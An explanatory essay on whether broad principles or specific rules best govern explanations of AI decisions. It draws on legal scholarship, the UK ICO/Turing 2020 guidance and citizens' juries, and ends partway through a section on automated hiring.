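# Principles or rules for explaining AI decisions, and whether one framework can guide every sector

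## Explanations, principles and rules: the background

An explanation of an AI decision is information that an organisation gives a person about how an AI system works or why it produced a particular result. Lenders use such systems to score loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, hospitals to read scans, and government offices to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Most of these systems rely on a model, a program that has learned patterns from past records instead of following steps a programmer wrote. A model may contain anywhere from a dozen numbers to many billions, and even the people who built a large one can struggle to say why it scored one person above another. Explainability is the extent to which somebody can explain a system's workings and results to a human. A scorecard that adds up points for income and debt is much easier to explain than a large neural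 network.

Regulators in many countries want organisations to explain the decisions they make with AI. Some have published sector-neutral frameworks, which set out broad principles for organisations in every field. Others have written specific rules for one kind of decision. Whether one framework can usefully guide a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency depends partly on how principles and rules work, and partly on who needs the explanation.

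The affected person, such as a refused borrower, may want to know whether the organisation relied on a wrong fact, whether a complaint is worth making, or what to change before applying again. The user is a member of staff, such as a loan officer or a radiologist, who has to judge when to rely on the system's output and when to overrule it. A regulator wants evidence that the organisation is obeying the law, and can read technical documents that would be useless to a borrower. An error rate across 50,000 past cases may be exactly what the regulator needs, but it does not explain why a particular borrower was refused.

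These people need two kinds of explanation, in different proportions. An individual explanation covers one result, such as why a lender refused a particular applicant. A general explanation, which technical writers often call "global", covers the whole system, including its purpose, data, accuracy and limits. The stakes for the affected person are highest in automated decision-making, where an organisation makes decisions about people with no meaningful human involvement. Data protection law adds duties for automated decisions that significantly affect the person.

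### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and refuses anyone above 12%. An applicant scores 18%, and the lender turns her down. The numbers here are invented. The average applicant scores 8%. This applicant's existing debt adds 5 percentage points, a missed payment adds 4 and a short credit history adds 3, while her income takes off 2:

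8 + 5 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 18

A breakdown like this typically comes from a post-hoc explanation tool, software that estimates after the fact which inputs most influenced a model's result. Two of the best known are SHAP, which divides among the inputs the difference between one result and the average, and LIME, which fits a simple model to cases similar to the one being explained. The 5 points for debt describe how the model treated this applicant compared with an average one, so repaying the debt would not necessarily lower her score by 5 points.

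The lender could truthfully explain its decision to her in several ways. It could give the general explanation that it uses an automated model trained on past loans. It could name debt as the main reason, list all three adverse factors, or show the full calculation and the cut-off. The wording of the legal requirement determines which of these the lender must send.

### Before or after the conduct

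A principle is a broad requirement, such as "explain refusals clearly", that leaves the organisation, and later a regulator or court, to decide how it applies to a case. A rule is a specific requirement that sets out in advance what must happen, who must do it and when, such as "within 30 days, send the applicant the main reasons for the refusal, up to four". US legal writers usually call a principle a "standard".

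*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules from principles by when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while the content of a principle is settled afterwards by whoever judges what a person or firm did. Drivers know a speed limit of 70 miles per hour before they set out, but a court decides what a duty to drive at a reasonable speed meant for a particular driver only after considering the road, weather and traffic that day.

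Timing decides who pays for working out the answer, and how often. A rule costs more to write, because the regulator has to investigate the subject first. A principle is cheaper to write and dearer to use, because everyone who wants to comply must work out what it means for them, and so must whoever judges them later. If *n* is the number of decisions that the requirement governs, the comparison is:

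- total cost of a rule = *R* + *r* × *n*
- total cost of a principle = *P* + *p* × *n*

Writing a rule costs *R* and writing a principle costs *P*, with *R* the larger. Applying them to one decision costs *r* and *p* respectively, with *p* the larger. The rule becomes cheaper overall once the number of decisions, *n*, exceeds (*R* − *P*) ÷ (*p* − *r*).

In a made-up example about credit refusals, a regulator spends £200,000 on research and consultation to write a rule, which then costs £50 per refusal to follow. A principle costs £20,000 to write and £500 per refusal to follow, mostly in legal advice and staff time. The total costs are equal at 400 refusals (£180,000 ÷ £450). For 100 refusals, the principle costs £70,000 in total and the rule £205,000, while for 10,000 refusals the principle costs £5.02 million and the rule £700,000.

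Frequency also affects behaviour. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A lender that can look up the answer is more likely to comply than one that has to guess how a court will rule in three years.

A framework for all sectors would cover an enormous number of AI decisions, but a large *n* favours rules only when one answer can be used many times. A loan refusal, a cancer scan and a job rejection may not share an answer. If they don't, the regulator must either write a separate rule for each, which multiplies *R*, or write one rule that fits some cases badly. Lawyers call such a rule over-inclusive where it catches conduct it should leave alone, and under-inclusive where it misses conduct it should catch.

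### Four dimensions that debate runs together

Debates about principles and rules are often about more than wording. "Principles" tends to suggest standards that are broad, voluntary, common to all fields and lightly enforced, while "rules" suggests ones that are narrow, binding, specific to a sector and strictly enforced. These features can be chosen separately. A duty to explain loan refusals, for example, could be binding and specific to lending but broadly worded.

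| Dimension | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| How specific the text is | "Explain refusals clearly" | "Within 30 days, send up to four main reasons" |
| Whether it binds | Advice on a regulator's website | A duty in law, with penalties |
| How many sectors it covers | Every organisation that uses AI | Consumer lenders only |
| Whether anyone checks | Nobody asks to see the letters | An examiner samples the letters each year |

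A text can be abstract or detailed, and binding or voluntary, in any combination. Detailed texts are often voluntary. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that in most legal systems legislation is fairly abstract, regulations add detail to it, and technical standards add detail to the regulations. The standards are the most detailed of the three and are voluntary, although in the EU a firm that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have complied with the law.

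Guidance, meaning a regulator's published advice on how to meet the law or follow good practice, is usually not binding in itself. The UK's 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, for example, is not binding and covers every sector. The US notice rule for credit refusals is binding, applies only to lenders and requires specific reasons. If American lenders explain their decisions better than British employers do, the cause could be the rule's wording, its legal force, its narrower scope or the way it is supervised. Much of the evidence on explanation requirements has this problem, and only experiments that change one factor at a time avoid it.

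Specificity covers both how much detail a law contains and when that detail is supplied, which Kaplow (2012) treats as separate questions in *General Characteristics of Rules*. The rule "give one reason" is crude, but a lender knows it beforehand. A court deciding whether a letter was "clear" may weigh a dozen features of it, but the ruling comes too late to help the lender who wrote the letter.

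### Certainty, flexibility, box-ticking and ageing

Rules give certainty because a lender can read one and know whether it has complied, and a regulator can verify this without much argument. But rules are rigid, since the regulator has to know the right behaviour before writing it down. Schuett and colleagues observe that a principle works even where nobody yet knows what good behaviour looks like, and that it makes firms, which are more likely to have the expertise, responsible for finding out. Firms may invent better methods as a result, but they may also do too little or too much, depending on their appetite for risk.

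The standard complaint against rules is that they encourage box-ticking, where an organisation meets the letter of a requirement but loses sight of its purpose, or looks for gaps. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the carmaker designed engines that passed emissions tests but would have failed them on the road. The equivalent in lending would be a rejection notice that gives "insufficient score" as the reason.

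Rules also go out of date faster than principles, especially where the technology is changing. For example, a rule written for paper scorecards might require lenders to report the four items on which an applicant lost the most points. That would make little sense for a system that reads bank statements and writes a paragraph of assessment. The principle "Explain refusals clearly" would still apply, but the lender would find it no more helpful than before.

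Governments have tried principles on the largest scale in financial regulation. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examined the approach of the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's main financial regulator. Supporters valued the approach for its flexibility and durability, and expected it to make firms focus more on outcomes and less on procedure. Critics, especially lawyers, objected that firms could not predict what the regulator would accept and that it could in effect act retrospectively. Others complained that principles let firms get away with doing the minimum.

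Black thought both camps could be right at once, in different parts of the same regime. Flexibility ought to encourage innovation in how firms comply, yet uncertainty about what enforcers will accept can make firms very cautious. Principles give firms' compliance departments freedom that they may be too weak to use. The approach can strengthen trust between regulator and firm, but it depends on some trust already being there. She noted that the FSA's handbook still ran to several thousand pages, and argued for a mixture in which detailed rules support the principles in some areas and principles stop firms from exploiting gaps between the rules.

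Black (2010) wrote in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that regulators and firms saw principles as the solution before the financial crisis, but that people afterwards saw them as the source of the problem, a light-touch approach that had trusted firms too much. The FSA dropped the label "principles based regulation" and adopted "outcome based regulation" instead. The episode is weaker evidence against principles than their loss of reputation suggests, because detailed rules also fared poorly in the crisis, and Japan's financial regulator and the UK's Legal Services Board were adopting principles at about the time the FSA was retreating from them.

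Black's 2010 paper separated "formal" principles-based regulation, where principles dominate the written texts, from the "substantive" kind, where regulator and firm discuss the purpose of a requirement and the regulator responds to how the firm has behaved. Either can exist without the other. Principles expose firms to what Black called interpretive risk, the risk of reading a requirement differently from whoever finally decides what it means. A regulator can make a wrong reading less likely by issuing guidance, or its consequences less serious by enforcing with restraint. If it punishes every small mistake, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principles will not last. Black also reports the regulation scholar Robert Baldwin's point that negotiation over principles suits firms that know what they should do and intend to do it, while clear rules work better against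 firms that are ignorant and unwilling.

### Evidence from nursing homes

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, studied nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States and found that inspectors applied vague requirements more consistently than precise ones, although almost everyone in this debate assumes the opposite.

Australia adopted 31 broad standards in 1987, including that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home offer a "homelike environment". The US had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors there also checked state regulations, which brought the total to more than a thousand. John and Valerie Braithwaite, researchers at the Australian National University, were at first embarrassed by the Australian list and doubted that anyone could rate homes against it reliably.

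The Australian study covered 50 homes in two states. A single experienced nurse inspected each home during the same visit as the government's team of two or three. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards with each other until both had settled their ratings on a three-point scale. The reliability coefficient for their total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even on "homelike environment", they gave the same rating in 88% of homes.

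American studies found far less agreement. In 21 Tennessee homes, a second team arrived a day after the first and cited only a quarter of the regulations the first team had cited. In a Wisconsin project, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and agreed on 8% of 437 recorded failings. The best American result, 58% agreement, came from 13 homes where both teams were present at the same time.

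The Braithwaites and their colleagues, who watched more than a hundred inspections, attribute this to the fact that nobody can hold a thousand requirements in mind. Inspectors forgot some requirements and cited familiar ones repeatedly. A team that included a pharmacist found pharmacy problems. Inspectors often decided first that something was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite, so the long list widened the discretion it was supposed to narrow. Australian teams could discuss all 31 of their standards, write out the good and bad points for each, and defend the result to the home's managers. American managers had learned to produce records that matched the inspectors' forms, and one told the researchers, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance."

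These findings call for caution because the samples were small, and the Braithwaites themselves acknowledge that their hypothesis may be wrong. With 500 standards, there are many more ways to file the same failing differently, so some of the American disagreement comes from how failings are counted. The American figures also count only the failings that teams cited, while the Australian percentages include homes where both sides found nothing amiss. The Braithwaites partly answer this objection by reporting that Australian raters agreed about as often on bad ratings as on good ones.

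A more important limit for explanations is that inspectors can agree on a rating and all be wrong. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the Australian visits missed. Australia's standards were also broad only in wording. They were binding on every home and covered a single industry, inspectors visited to check them, and 93% of directors of nursing had attended a course on what they meant. Even so, the Braithwaites suspected that inspectors in different states applied them differently. The study is good evidence that a short list of broad requirements can work within one field whose members talk to each other. Employers, hospitals and lenders have no such common training, so a sector-neutral framework would have to work without it.

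### Principles first, rules later

Regulators can also change the mix of principles and rules over time. Schuett and colleagues propose this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Policymakers would start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and regulators would urgently build up their own expertise. As good practice emerged, the regime would probably become more rule-based. Some requirements can be more detailed than others even at the start, and Schuett and colleagues think a rule could already specify what information developers must report about their models.

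One way to decide how specific a requirement should be is to ask how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far firms' interests match the public's. Who should write the detail depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, and who can oversee whom.

The proposal is based on regulatory theory and has not been tried in practice. It rests on seven stated assumptions, and its proponents accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these are wrong. They also say that one assumption, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, could support either principles or rules, because firms that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. Regulation does not always become more detailed over time. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements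 and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after it had become clear that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents.

The same questions have mixed answers when applied to explanations. Another of the seven assumptions is that the regulated companies can live with legal uncertainty. Frontier developers can, because they are few and rich, but thousands of organisations use AI to refuse loans or reject job applicants, and many have no lawyer on staff. Credit refusals are frequent and fairly alike, so Kaplow's reasoning favours a rule for them, whereas a hospital trying out a new kind of diagnostic system may have no settled practice to write down. The case for starting with principles also depends heavily on regulators closely overseeing what firms do, not only publishing the principles.

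### Three tests of practical direction

A requirement or piece of guidance gives practical direction if it passes three tests. The action test is whether the organisation can tell from the text what to do in a given case. The checking test is whether an outsider can tell if the organisation did it. The use test is whether the recipient can use the resulting explanation, for example to correct a mistake, contest the decision or improve their next application.

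In the loan example, "Explain refusals clearly" gives the lender little guidance on what to do. The lender could send the sentence about its automated model, the single reason or the full calculation, and defend any of them as clear. An outsider would struggle to judge the explanation for the same reason, unless the regulator had built up a shared understanding of "clearly", as Australia's nursing-home inspectors did with their standards.

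The rule requiring lenders to state up to four main reasons within 30 days does better. The lender lists debt, the missed payment and the short credit history, in that order. An examiner can check the date and count the reasons from the letter alone. To check that these were the model's real reasons, the examiner also needs access to the lender's records and some agreement about which post-hoc tool to use, because two tools can rank the same factors differently.

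Giving the applicant an explanation she can use is harder still. Suppose she reads the letter, pays off the debt at the top of the list and applies again. Her score falls by the full 5 points to 13%, and the lender refuses her again. Removing any two of the three adverse factors would bring her below the 12% cutoff, but removing only one would not. A letter could be prompt, accurate and fully compliant without letting her work that out.

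## The UK's 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions

The UK has made the most thorough attempt to advise every sector at once. In May 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It applies to any organisation that uses AI to make or support decisions about people. The 2022 version runs to more than 130 pages, with separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers.

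### From an industry review to Project ExplAIn

The guidance originated in an independent review on growing the UK's AI industry, which Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti published in October 2017. One of their recommendations for encouraging organisations to take up AI was that the ICO and the Turing should develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The government gave the two bodies this task in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018.

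The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute began Project ExplAIn by finding out what the public wanted. They used citizens' juries, in which small groups of ordinary people spend several days hearing and discussing evidence before answering a policy question. Surveys and focus groups seemed too quick for such a complicated subject, according to the interim report, *Project explAIn* (2019).

### Two citizens' juries

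The ICO and a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester jointly commissioned two juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each had 18 members and sat for five days in February 2019. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that 451 people applied for the 36 places. The organisers chose a group that roughly matched England's population in age, sex and ethnicity, and the respondents to a national survey in attitudes to automation.

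The jurors first heard from a specialist on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, a data protection lawyer, and two experts, one arguing for accuracy and the other for explanations. They then considered four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job candidates, and choosing which offenders go to a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. For each, they chose which of three imaginary systems the organisation should use. System A was right 75% of the time, and a person could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was right 85% of the time and showed which factors mattered but not how. System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

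| Situation | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important | Chose A (75%, full explanation) | Chose B (85%, partial) | Chose C (95%, none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 10 of 36 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 13 of 36 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 24 of 36 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offender selection | 26 of 36 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Many jurors wanted explanations but would not give up accuracy for them. Thirteen thought a kidney patient should get an explanation, but only three would accept a less accurate match to provide it. For recruitment, two-thirds thought explanations were important, and the most popular choice was system B, the compromise between accuracy and explanation.

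The jurors' reasons are more useful than the totals. In the health cases they cared about speed and fixing the problem, and thought an explanation would do little for patients who could not change the biological facts behind the result. A kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. In recruitment they worried less about lower accuracy, because a vacancy may have no single best candidate, and saw more value in feedback that helps people with their next application. In the criminal justice case they wanted explanations so that offenders could challenge a decision or learn from it, and the police could show it was unbiased. No juror thought organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one wanted an explanation where a human decision-maker would not normally give one.

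The sample of 36 people was small, and the recruitment result is unreliable. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B. The gap between the health cases and the criminal justice case is too wide to attribute to the small sample, but the study's design may have widened it. In the health cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke charity's support worker, whereas the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. The juries also had to accept that more explanation meant less accuracy. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledged that some experts call this a false choice, and van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. Some people in industry asked whether the jurors would have given up explanations so readily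 if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis.

Two gaps matter more for guidance on what to tell people. Nobody asked the jurors what an explanation should contain, what form it should take or when people should receive it, and none of the four situations involved lending.

van der Veer and colleagues concluded that a blanket entitlement to explanations might not match what citizens want, and that policymakers should consider making rules specific to each domain. The paper's co-authors included Alex Hubbard and Carl Wiper, who both worked at ICO. ICO and the Turing drew a different lesson from the same votes. They kept a single text for every domain and made attention to context one of its principles.

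### What the industry roundtables added

In March 2019 the project team held three discussions with people who build, buy or oversee AI systems. One was for data scientists and researchers, one for chief data officers and other executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. Most participants found the jurors' expectations modest and achievable. Some executives said that firms blame technical difficulty when the real obstacles are cost and staff. Firms also differed in who was responsible for explanations. In some it was the legal department, in others several teams shared the job, and some had assigned it to nobody.

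Participants worried that too much detail could increase distrust, reveal commercial secrets, expose other people's personal data or help applicants game the system. They wanted to know which parts of the guidance were legal requirements and which were good practice. Most agreed that it should not be too prescriptive and should leave firms room to innovate, although the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute also found that organisations wanted direction on what information to give, how to present it and when.

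That preference for flexibility came from an unrepresentative group. Of the 57 participants, 43 came from the private sector, and few of them worked for small or medium-sized firms, which make up over 99% of UK businesses and gain the most from a text they can simply follow.

### Good practice on top of binding law

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute offer the guidance as good practice that also helps organisations meet legal duties set out elsewhere. It is not a statutory code of practice, and departing from it does not in itself break the law.

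The main duties to explain AI decisions come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept in its own version after leaving. If a lender refused a loan with no human involvement, the GDPR as it stood in 2020 required the lender to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. The applicant could also ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result. Where a person makes the final decision with AI's help, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute conclude from the GDPR's broader principles of fairness, transparency and accountability that the organisation should still explain the decision. They also cite the Equality Act 2010 and, for decisions by public bodies, judicial review.

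The guidance has some force in practice because the ICO wrote it and also audits organisations. Hubbard wrote in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* (2019) that it would inform how the ICO assesses them. An organisation under audit would have to produce the records that the guidance recommends keeping. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) reports that regulations made in 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

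### Four principles and six types of explanation

ICO and The Alan Turing Institute start from four principles, which they describe as "a broad steer on what to think about".

- **Be transparent.** Tell people in advance that AI will play a part, and then give them a truthful explanation, suitably presented, at the right time.
- **Be accountable.** Put named roles in charge of explanations, give people a human to contact, and keep evidence of the choices made.
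- **Consider context.** Fit the model, the explanation and the oversight to the setting and the person.
- **Reflect on impacts.** Think through the effects on individuals and on society, before building the system and again once it is running.

The first two extend duties already in the GDPR. None of the four would tell a lender what to write, so ICO and the Turing add a list of six types of explanation. Each has a process side, which covers how the organisation designed and ran the system, and an outcome side, which covers one decision. The outcome side corresponds roughly to an individual explanation. For the refused borrower, whom the lender's model scored at 18% against a cut-off of 12%, the types might look like this:

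| Type | Process: what the lender did | Outcome: what happened to her |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Chose a model whose reasoning it can explain | Debt, a missed payment and a short credit history raised her score |
| Responsibility | Decided which teams build, run and answer for the system | Whom to ask for a human review, and how long it takes |
| Data | Checked where the past loan records came from and how good they were | Which facts about her the model used, and where the lender got them |
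| Fairness | Tested the model for bias and corrected it | Whether similar applicants received the same answer |
| Safety and performance | Measured accuracy and monitors it | Whether the system was working properly when it scored her |
| Impact | Assessed the effects on applicants and on society | What the refusal means for her, and what could change the result |

An organisation need not give everyone every type of explanation. It decides which types to prioritise by considering five contextual factors. Perhaps the most important is domain, meaning the sector or setting. The safety and performance explanation takes priority in a safety-critical setting, and the fairness explanation does in a setting with a history of discrimination. Impact is how much the decision can affect someone's life. Data is whether the model uses biological facts, which people usually cannot change, or facts about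 behaviour, which they may be able to change or dispute. Urgency is how quickly someone has to act on the decision, and audience is what the recipient already knows.

The juries clearly influenced these factors. Urgency mattered to jurors in the stroke case, and the difference between biological and behavioural data was their reason for caring less about explanations in medicine. The ICO and the Turing admit that the factors are not a formula. On impact, they say there is "no hard and fast rule" and recommend judging each case separately.

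### From context to a finished explanation

The practical part of the guidance turns this into six tasks, which the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute expect organisations to overlap and repeat as needed.

1. Choose the types of explanation to prioritise before designing or buying the system. Rationale and responsibility should be among them in most cases.
2. Collect and prepare data with explanation in mind. Someone labelling X-rays, for example, should record why an image shows a tumour as well as the fact that it does, so that doctors can refer to the reason later.
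3. Build or buy a system from which staff can extract its reasons.
4. Turn statistical reasons into everyday ones, and check that they make sense for the person concerned. A hiring model may reject a candidate because long unemployment goes with poor performance in its training data. If the candidate spent those years caring for a relative, the reviewer should question whether the pattern applies.
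5. Train the staff who use the results. Some people defer to a computer too readily and others ignore it out of distrust, and the training should cover both.
6. Present the explanation. The organisation should explain its process before the decision and the outcome afterwards. It can put the most important types in a first layer and the rest a click away, and it should let people discuss the decision with a competent human.

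The firmest advice is in the third task. For decisions that rely on social or demographic data, the ICO and the Turing recommend the most interpretable model available and advise organisations to avoid "black box" systems, whose workings people cannot follow. They list 11 techniques as broadly interpretable, including decision trees and several kinds of regression, and four as black boxes, including random forests and neural networks. Image recognition may need a black box, but an organisation should weigh the risks before using one and have post-hoc explanation tools good enough for its domain. The ICO and the Turing warn that these tools only approximate the model and that relying on them too heavily can mislead.

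The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute found that banks and insurers already did something similar, using interpretable models for decisions about customers and opaque "challenger" models in the background to test and improve them. The advice has since become harder to follow. A large language model is a neural network, so a lender that uses one to read bank statements and recommend refusals is doing what the guidance advises against.

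The last part of the guidance gives roles to product managers, developers, the staff who use the results, compliance teams and senior managers. An organisation that buys a system remains responsible for it, and may need a second model to explain the results if the product cannot. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute suggest keeping records for eight stages, from the decision to use AI through to delivery, and logging each explanation with a reference number, a time and a link. They add that "it is up to you to decide what information is required".

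### The refused loan under the guidance

A lender that follows the guidance uses an interpretable model, because its data describe people's behaviour and because, in the view of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, credit decisions already have to meet rigorous standards of justification. It tells applicants about the model before they apply. If it refuses an application, it gives the reasons for that decision in plain language, so a letter mentioning only an automated model trained on past loans would not be enough. It names a team that can review the decision. It also makes information about data and fairness easy to find, because applicants may suspect bias.

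Even if two careful lenders use the same interpretable model and refuse the same applicant, each still has to decide how many reasons to give, whether to rank them, whether to reveal the score and the cut-off, and how soon to write to the applicant.

The first lender lists all three factors that counted against the applicant and the points for each, gives her score and the cut-off, and tells her that dealing with any one factor would not be enough. The second lender worries that applicants will game the model and competitors will copy it, so its letter gives debt as the main reason, mentions that other parts of her credit record counted, and includes a number to call for a review and a link to a page on fairness testing. The lender also records why it left out the rest.

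Both lenders can find support in the guidance. The ICO and the Turing allow an organisation to withhold details such as the weight of each factor if it justifies and documents the choice. The second lender has a weaker case, because the ICO and the Turing also recommend starting from openness and see few risks in giving reasons outside areas such as fraud detection. But the guidance doesn't specify when documented caution becomes excessive. The choice matters to the applicant because only the first letter tells her that paying off the debt would not be enough.

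The guidance encourages lenders to show people how a different result might have come about, as a possible part of an impact explanation. One of its checklists goes further, with an item for organisations to confirm that they have used tools for exploring alternative results, but that item is among the checks on supplementary tools, which lenders with simple models have less reason to consult.

The guidance therefore does best on the action test before the lender has built anything, and worst when someone is writing the letter. The checking test gives a similar result. An auditor can see whether the lender put someone in charge, recorded its reasons and kept copies of its letters, but would struggle to show from the guidance alone that the second letter was inadequate. Whether the applicant can use the letter she receives depends on which lender she chose.

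### Can one method serve every sector?

The argument for a single method is that every sector can use the same questions and reach different answers. The juries suggest that people want different things from a hospital and an employer, so any rule that fixed the content of explanations for both would suit one of them badly. The ICO and the Turing can use one text for both because their method takes context into account. A single method also covers uses of AI that no sector regulator has considered yet, and it lets a company that sells to hospitals and employers use one vocabulary.

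The examples from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute support using one framework across sectors up to a point, because the same steps lead to sensibly different priorities in hiring and medicine. For a system that filters job applications, they begin with rationale and responsibility, then add fairness because bias is the main worry in hiring. For a system that helps a radiologist find cancer, they begin the same way but add safety and performance, because a wrong diagnosis could be catastrophic.

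One objection to the guidance is that "consider the context" leaves organisations to make the hard judgement they wanted help with. The guidance's examples support this. The hiring example covers five of the six explanation types if impact and data, which may also be useful, are included. The diagnosis example covers three, with fairness as a possible fourth. In both cases the organisation should also make any other relevant types available, so the method mostly decides the order in which topics appear. An employer learns that it should explain fairness, but not what evidence of fairness a rejected candidate should receive, or how much.

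The cancer example also shows that considering context can produce more than one answer. The general advice on choosing explanations puts the rationale first for a diagnosis. The advice on biological data suggests patients may prefer to hear what the result means for them and whether the system is reliable, which is close to what the jurors thought about strokes. A hospital can reasonably reconcile the two by giving the rationale to the radiologist and putting it in a later layer for the patient, but it has to work out that solution itself.

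Leaving the judgement to organisations is less of a problem where the right explanation depends on local facts, such as whether a patient wants detail today, which a doctor knows and a regulator writing a rule does not. It is harder to defend for credit refusals, where Kaplow's reasoning favours a rule. Under the guidance, each lender must work out for itself how many reasons to give and whether to mention the cut-off, and applicants still get different explanations.

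The guidance is most definite where a sector already has standards. Its preference for transparent credit models rests on existing expectations in financial services, and its advice on diagnosis refers developers to medical requirements for the scope and depth of explanation people can reasonably expect. It also tells organisations to ask their own regulators about sector laws. The recruitment example, by contrast, cites no sector standard for what to tell a rejected candidate, so an employer following the same six tasks would have to set its own. The common method therefore works better as a supplement to sector standards than as a replacement for them. It adds advice that a rule about decision letters would miss, especially to decide what must be explained before choosing the model.

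## Automated hiring in the UK: what employers did, and the move to a statutory code

The 2020 guidance left employers to decide what to tell rejected candidates. The ICO has since closely examined what recruiting organisations tell people, so recruitment offers the best available evidence on whether the guidance changed anything.

Nobody appears to have compared the explanations that organisations gave before and after May 2020, or compared organisations that used the guidance with similar ones that did not. Either would be an ideal test of whether the guidance had an effect. The ICO first tried to find out by holding a consultation.

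### The ICO's review after one year

Hackston (2021), writing for the ICO in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, reported that the regulator had consulted 56 organisations that use personal data and AI to make decisions about their customers, including small firms, public bodies and established technology companies. Most of the feedback was favourable. Participants found the guidance useful and clear, and thought it was a good foundation for building explanations.

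Participants also complained that the guidance was too long, so the ICO published a separate summary. They found some parts of little use to small and medium-sized firms, because the level of detail suited larger organisations, while firms without the technical staff to build or support a system needed more help. They also wanted case studies. Hackston nonetheless concluded that the guidance was having a "material impact" among those who took part.

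That conclusion rests on what participants told the ICO, which wrote the guidance and can audit them. An organisation can find guidance useful without giving people better explanations. The ICO did not report examining any explanations or asking the people who received them, and it had no comparison group. "Material impact" could mean a redesigned refusal letter or an afternoon of staff training. The complaints deserve more weight than the praise, since participants had little to gain by inventing them. Hackston called the guidance an effective tool "for those who choose to use it", but did not establish how many did.

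### Who reads the regulator's advice

Interviews from 2024 suggest that many businesses never consult the ICO's guidance. *UKBDS 2024 Data protection policy qualitative research findings* (2025) covers 80 interviews with UK businesses, which the research company Ipsos conducted for the government as a follow-up to the UK Business Data Survey. Few businesses of any size knew much about the ICO or its guidance. Smaller ones saw it purely as an enforcer, and some were nervous about contacting it in case it reviewed them. The few small businesses that had consulted the guidance tended to feel that it wasn't written for firms of their size or in their sector.

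They got their advice elsewhere, from accountants, lawyers, IT suppliers and trade bodies. Trade bodies were popular because they sent out templates suited to the sector, such as model privacy notices. When someone asked one very small manufacturer for a copy of their data, the firm searched Google for the answer and then rang its accountant.

The interviews covered data protection in general, so they cannot show how many firms had heard of the guidance on explaining AI, and Ipsos warned against generalising from them. But Ipsos only interviewed businesses that had done something about data protection in the previous year, and other businesses are unlikely to be better informed. The preference for trade bodies matters for sector-neutral frameworks because it concerns who delivers the advice as well as its content. A recruitment version of the guidance might also go unread if the ICO only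 published it on its own website.

### Audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO carried out consensual audits of companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools* reports that the audits produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted or partly accepted every recommendation (ICO, 2024), including one to explain clearly to candidates how the tool would use their information. Doyle Clayton's *Recruiting the right AI*, a law firm's summary, lists transparency and explainability among the seven most common areas for improvement.

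Some of the tools had problems that the 2020 guidance should have helped to prevent. The guidance had identified bias as the main worry in hiring, yet the auditors found filters that let recruiters exclude candidates by protected characteristics, and software that guessed a person's gender or ethnicity from their name or application text. They also found gaps in testing for accuracy and bias, and large pools of data scraped from the internet, with the people concerned told little about it.

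Audits are much better evidence than opinions about a document because someone from outside examines the practice. But a supplier can accept a recommendation without acting on it. Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools* notes that the ICO left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data. The audits also looked mainly at suppliers, while the employer that uses the tool to make a decision has the duty to inform the candidate, so the ICO turned to employers next.

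### Employers who did not think they were automating decisions

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who agreed to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most used automated tools early in the process, before candidates had any direct contact with a person. They used the tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants, and for graduate and early-career roles where applicants have little experience to compare. Software scored CVs and written answers, ranked candidates on behavioural games, and in some cases assessed the language and tone of a video interview to predict the candidate's personality type.

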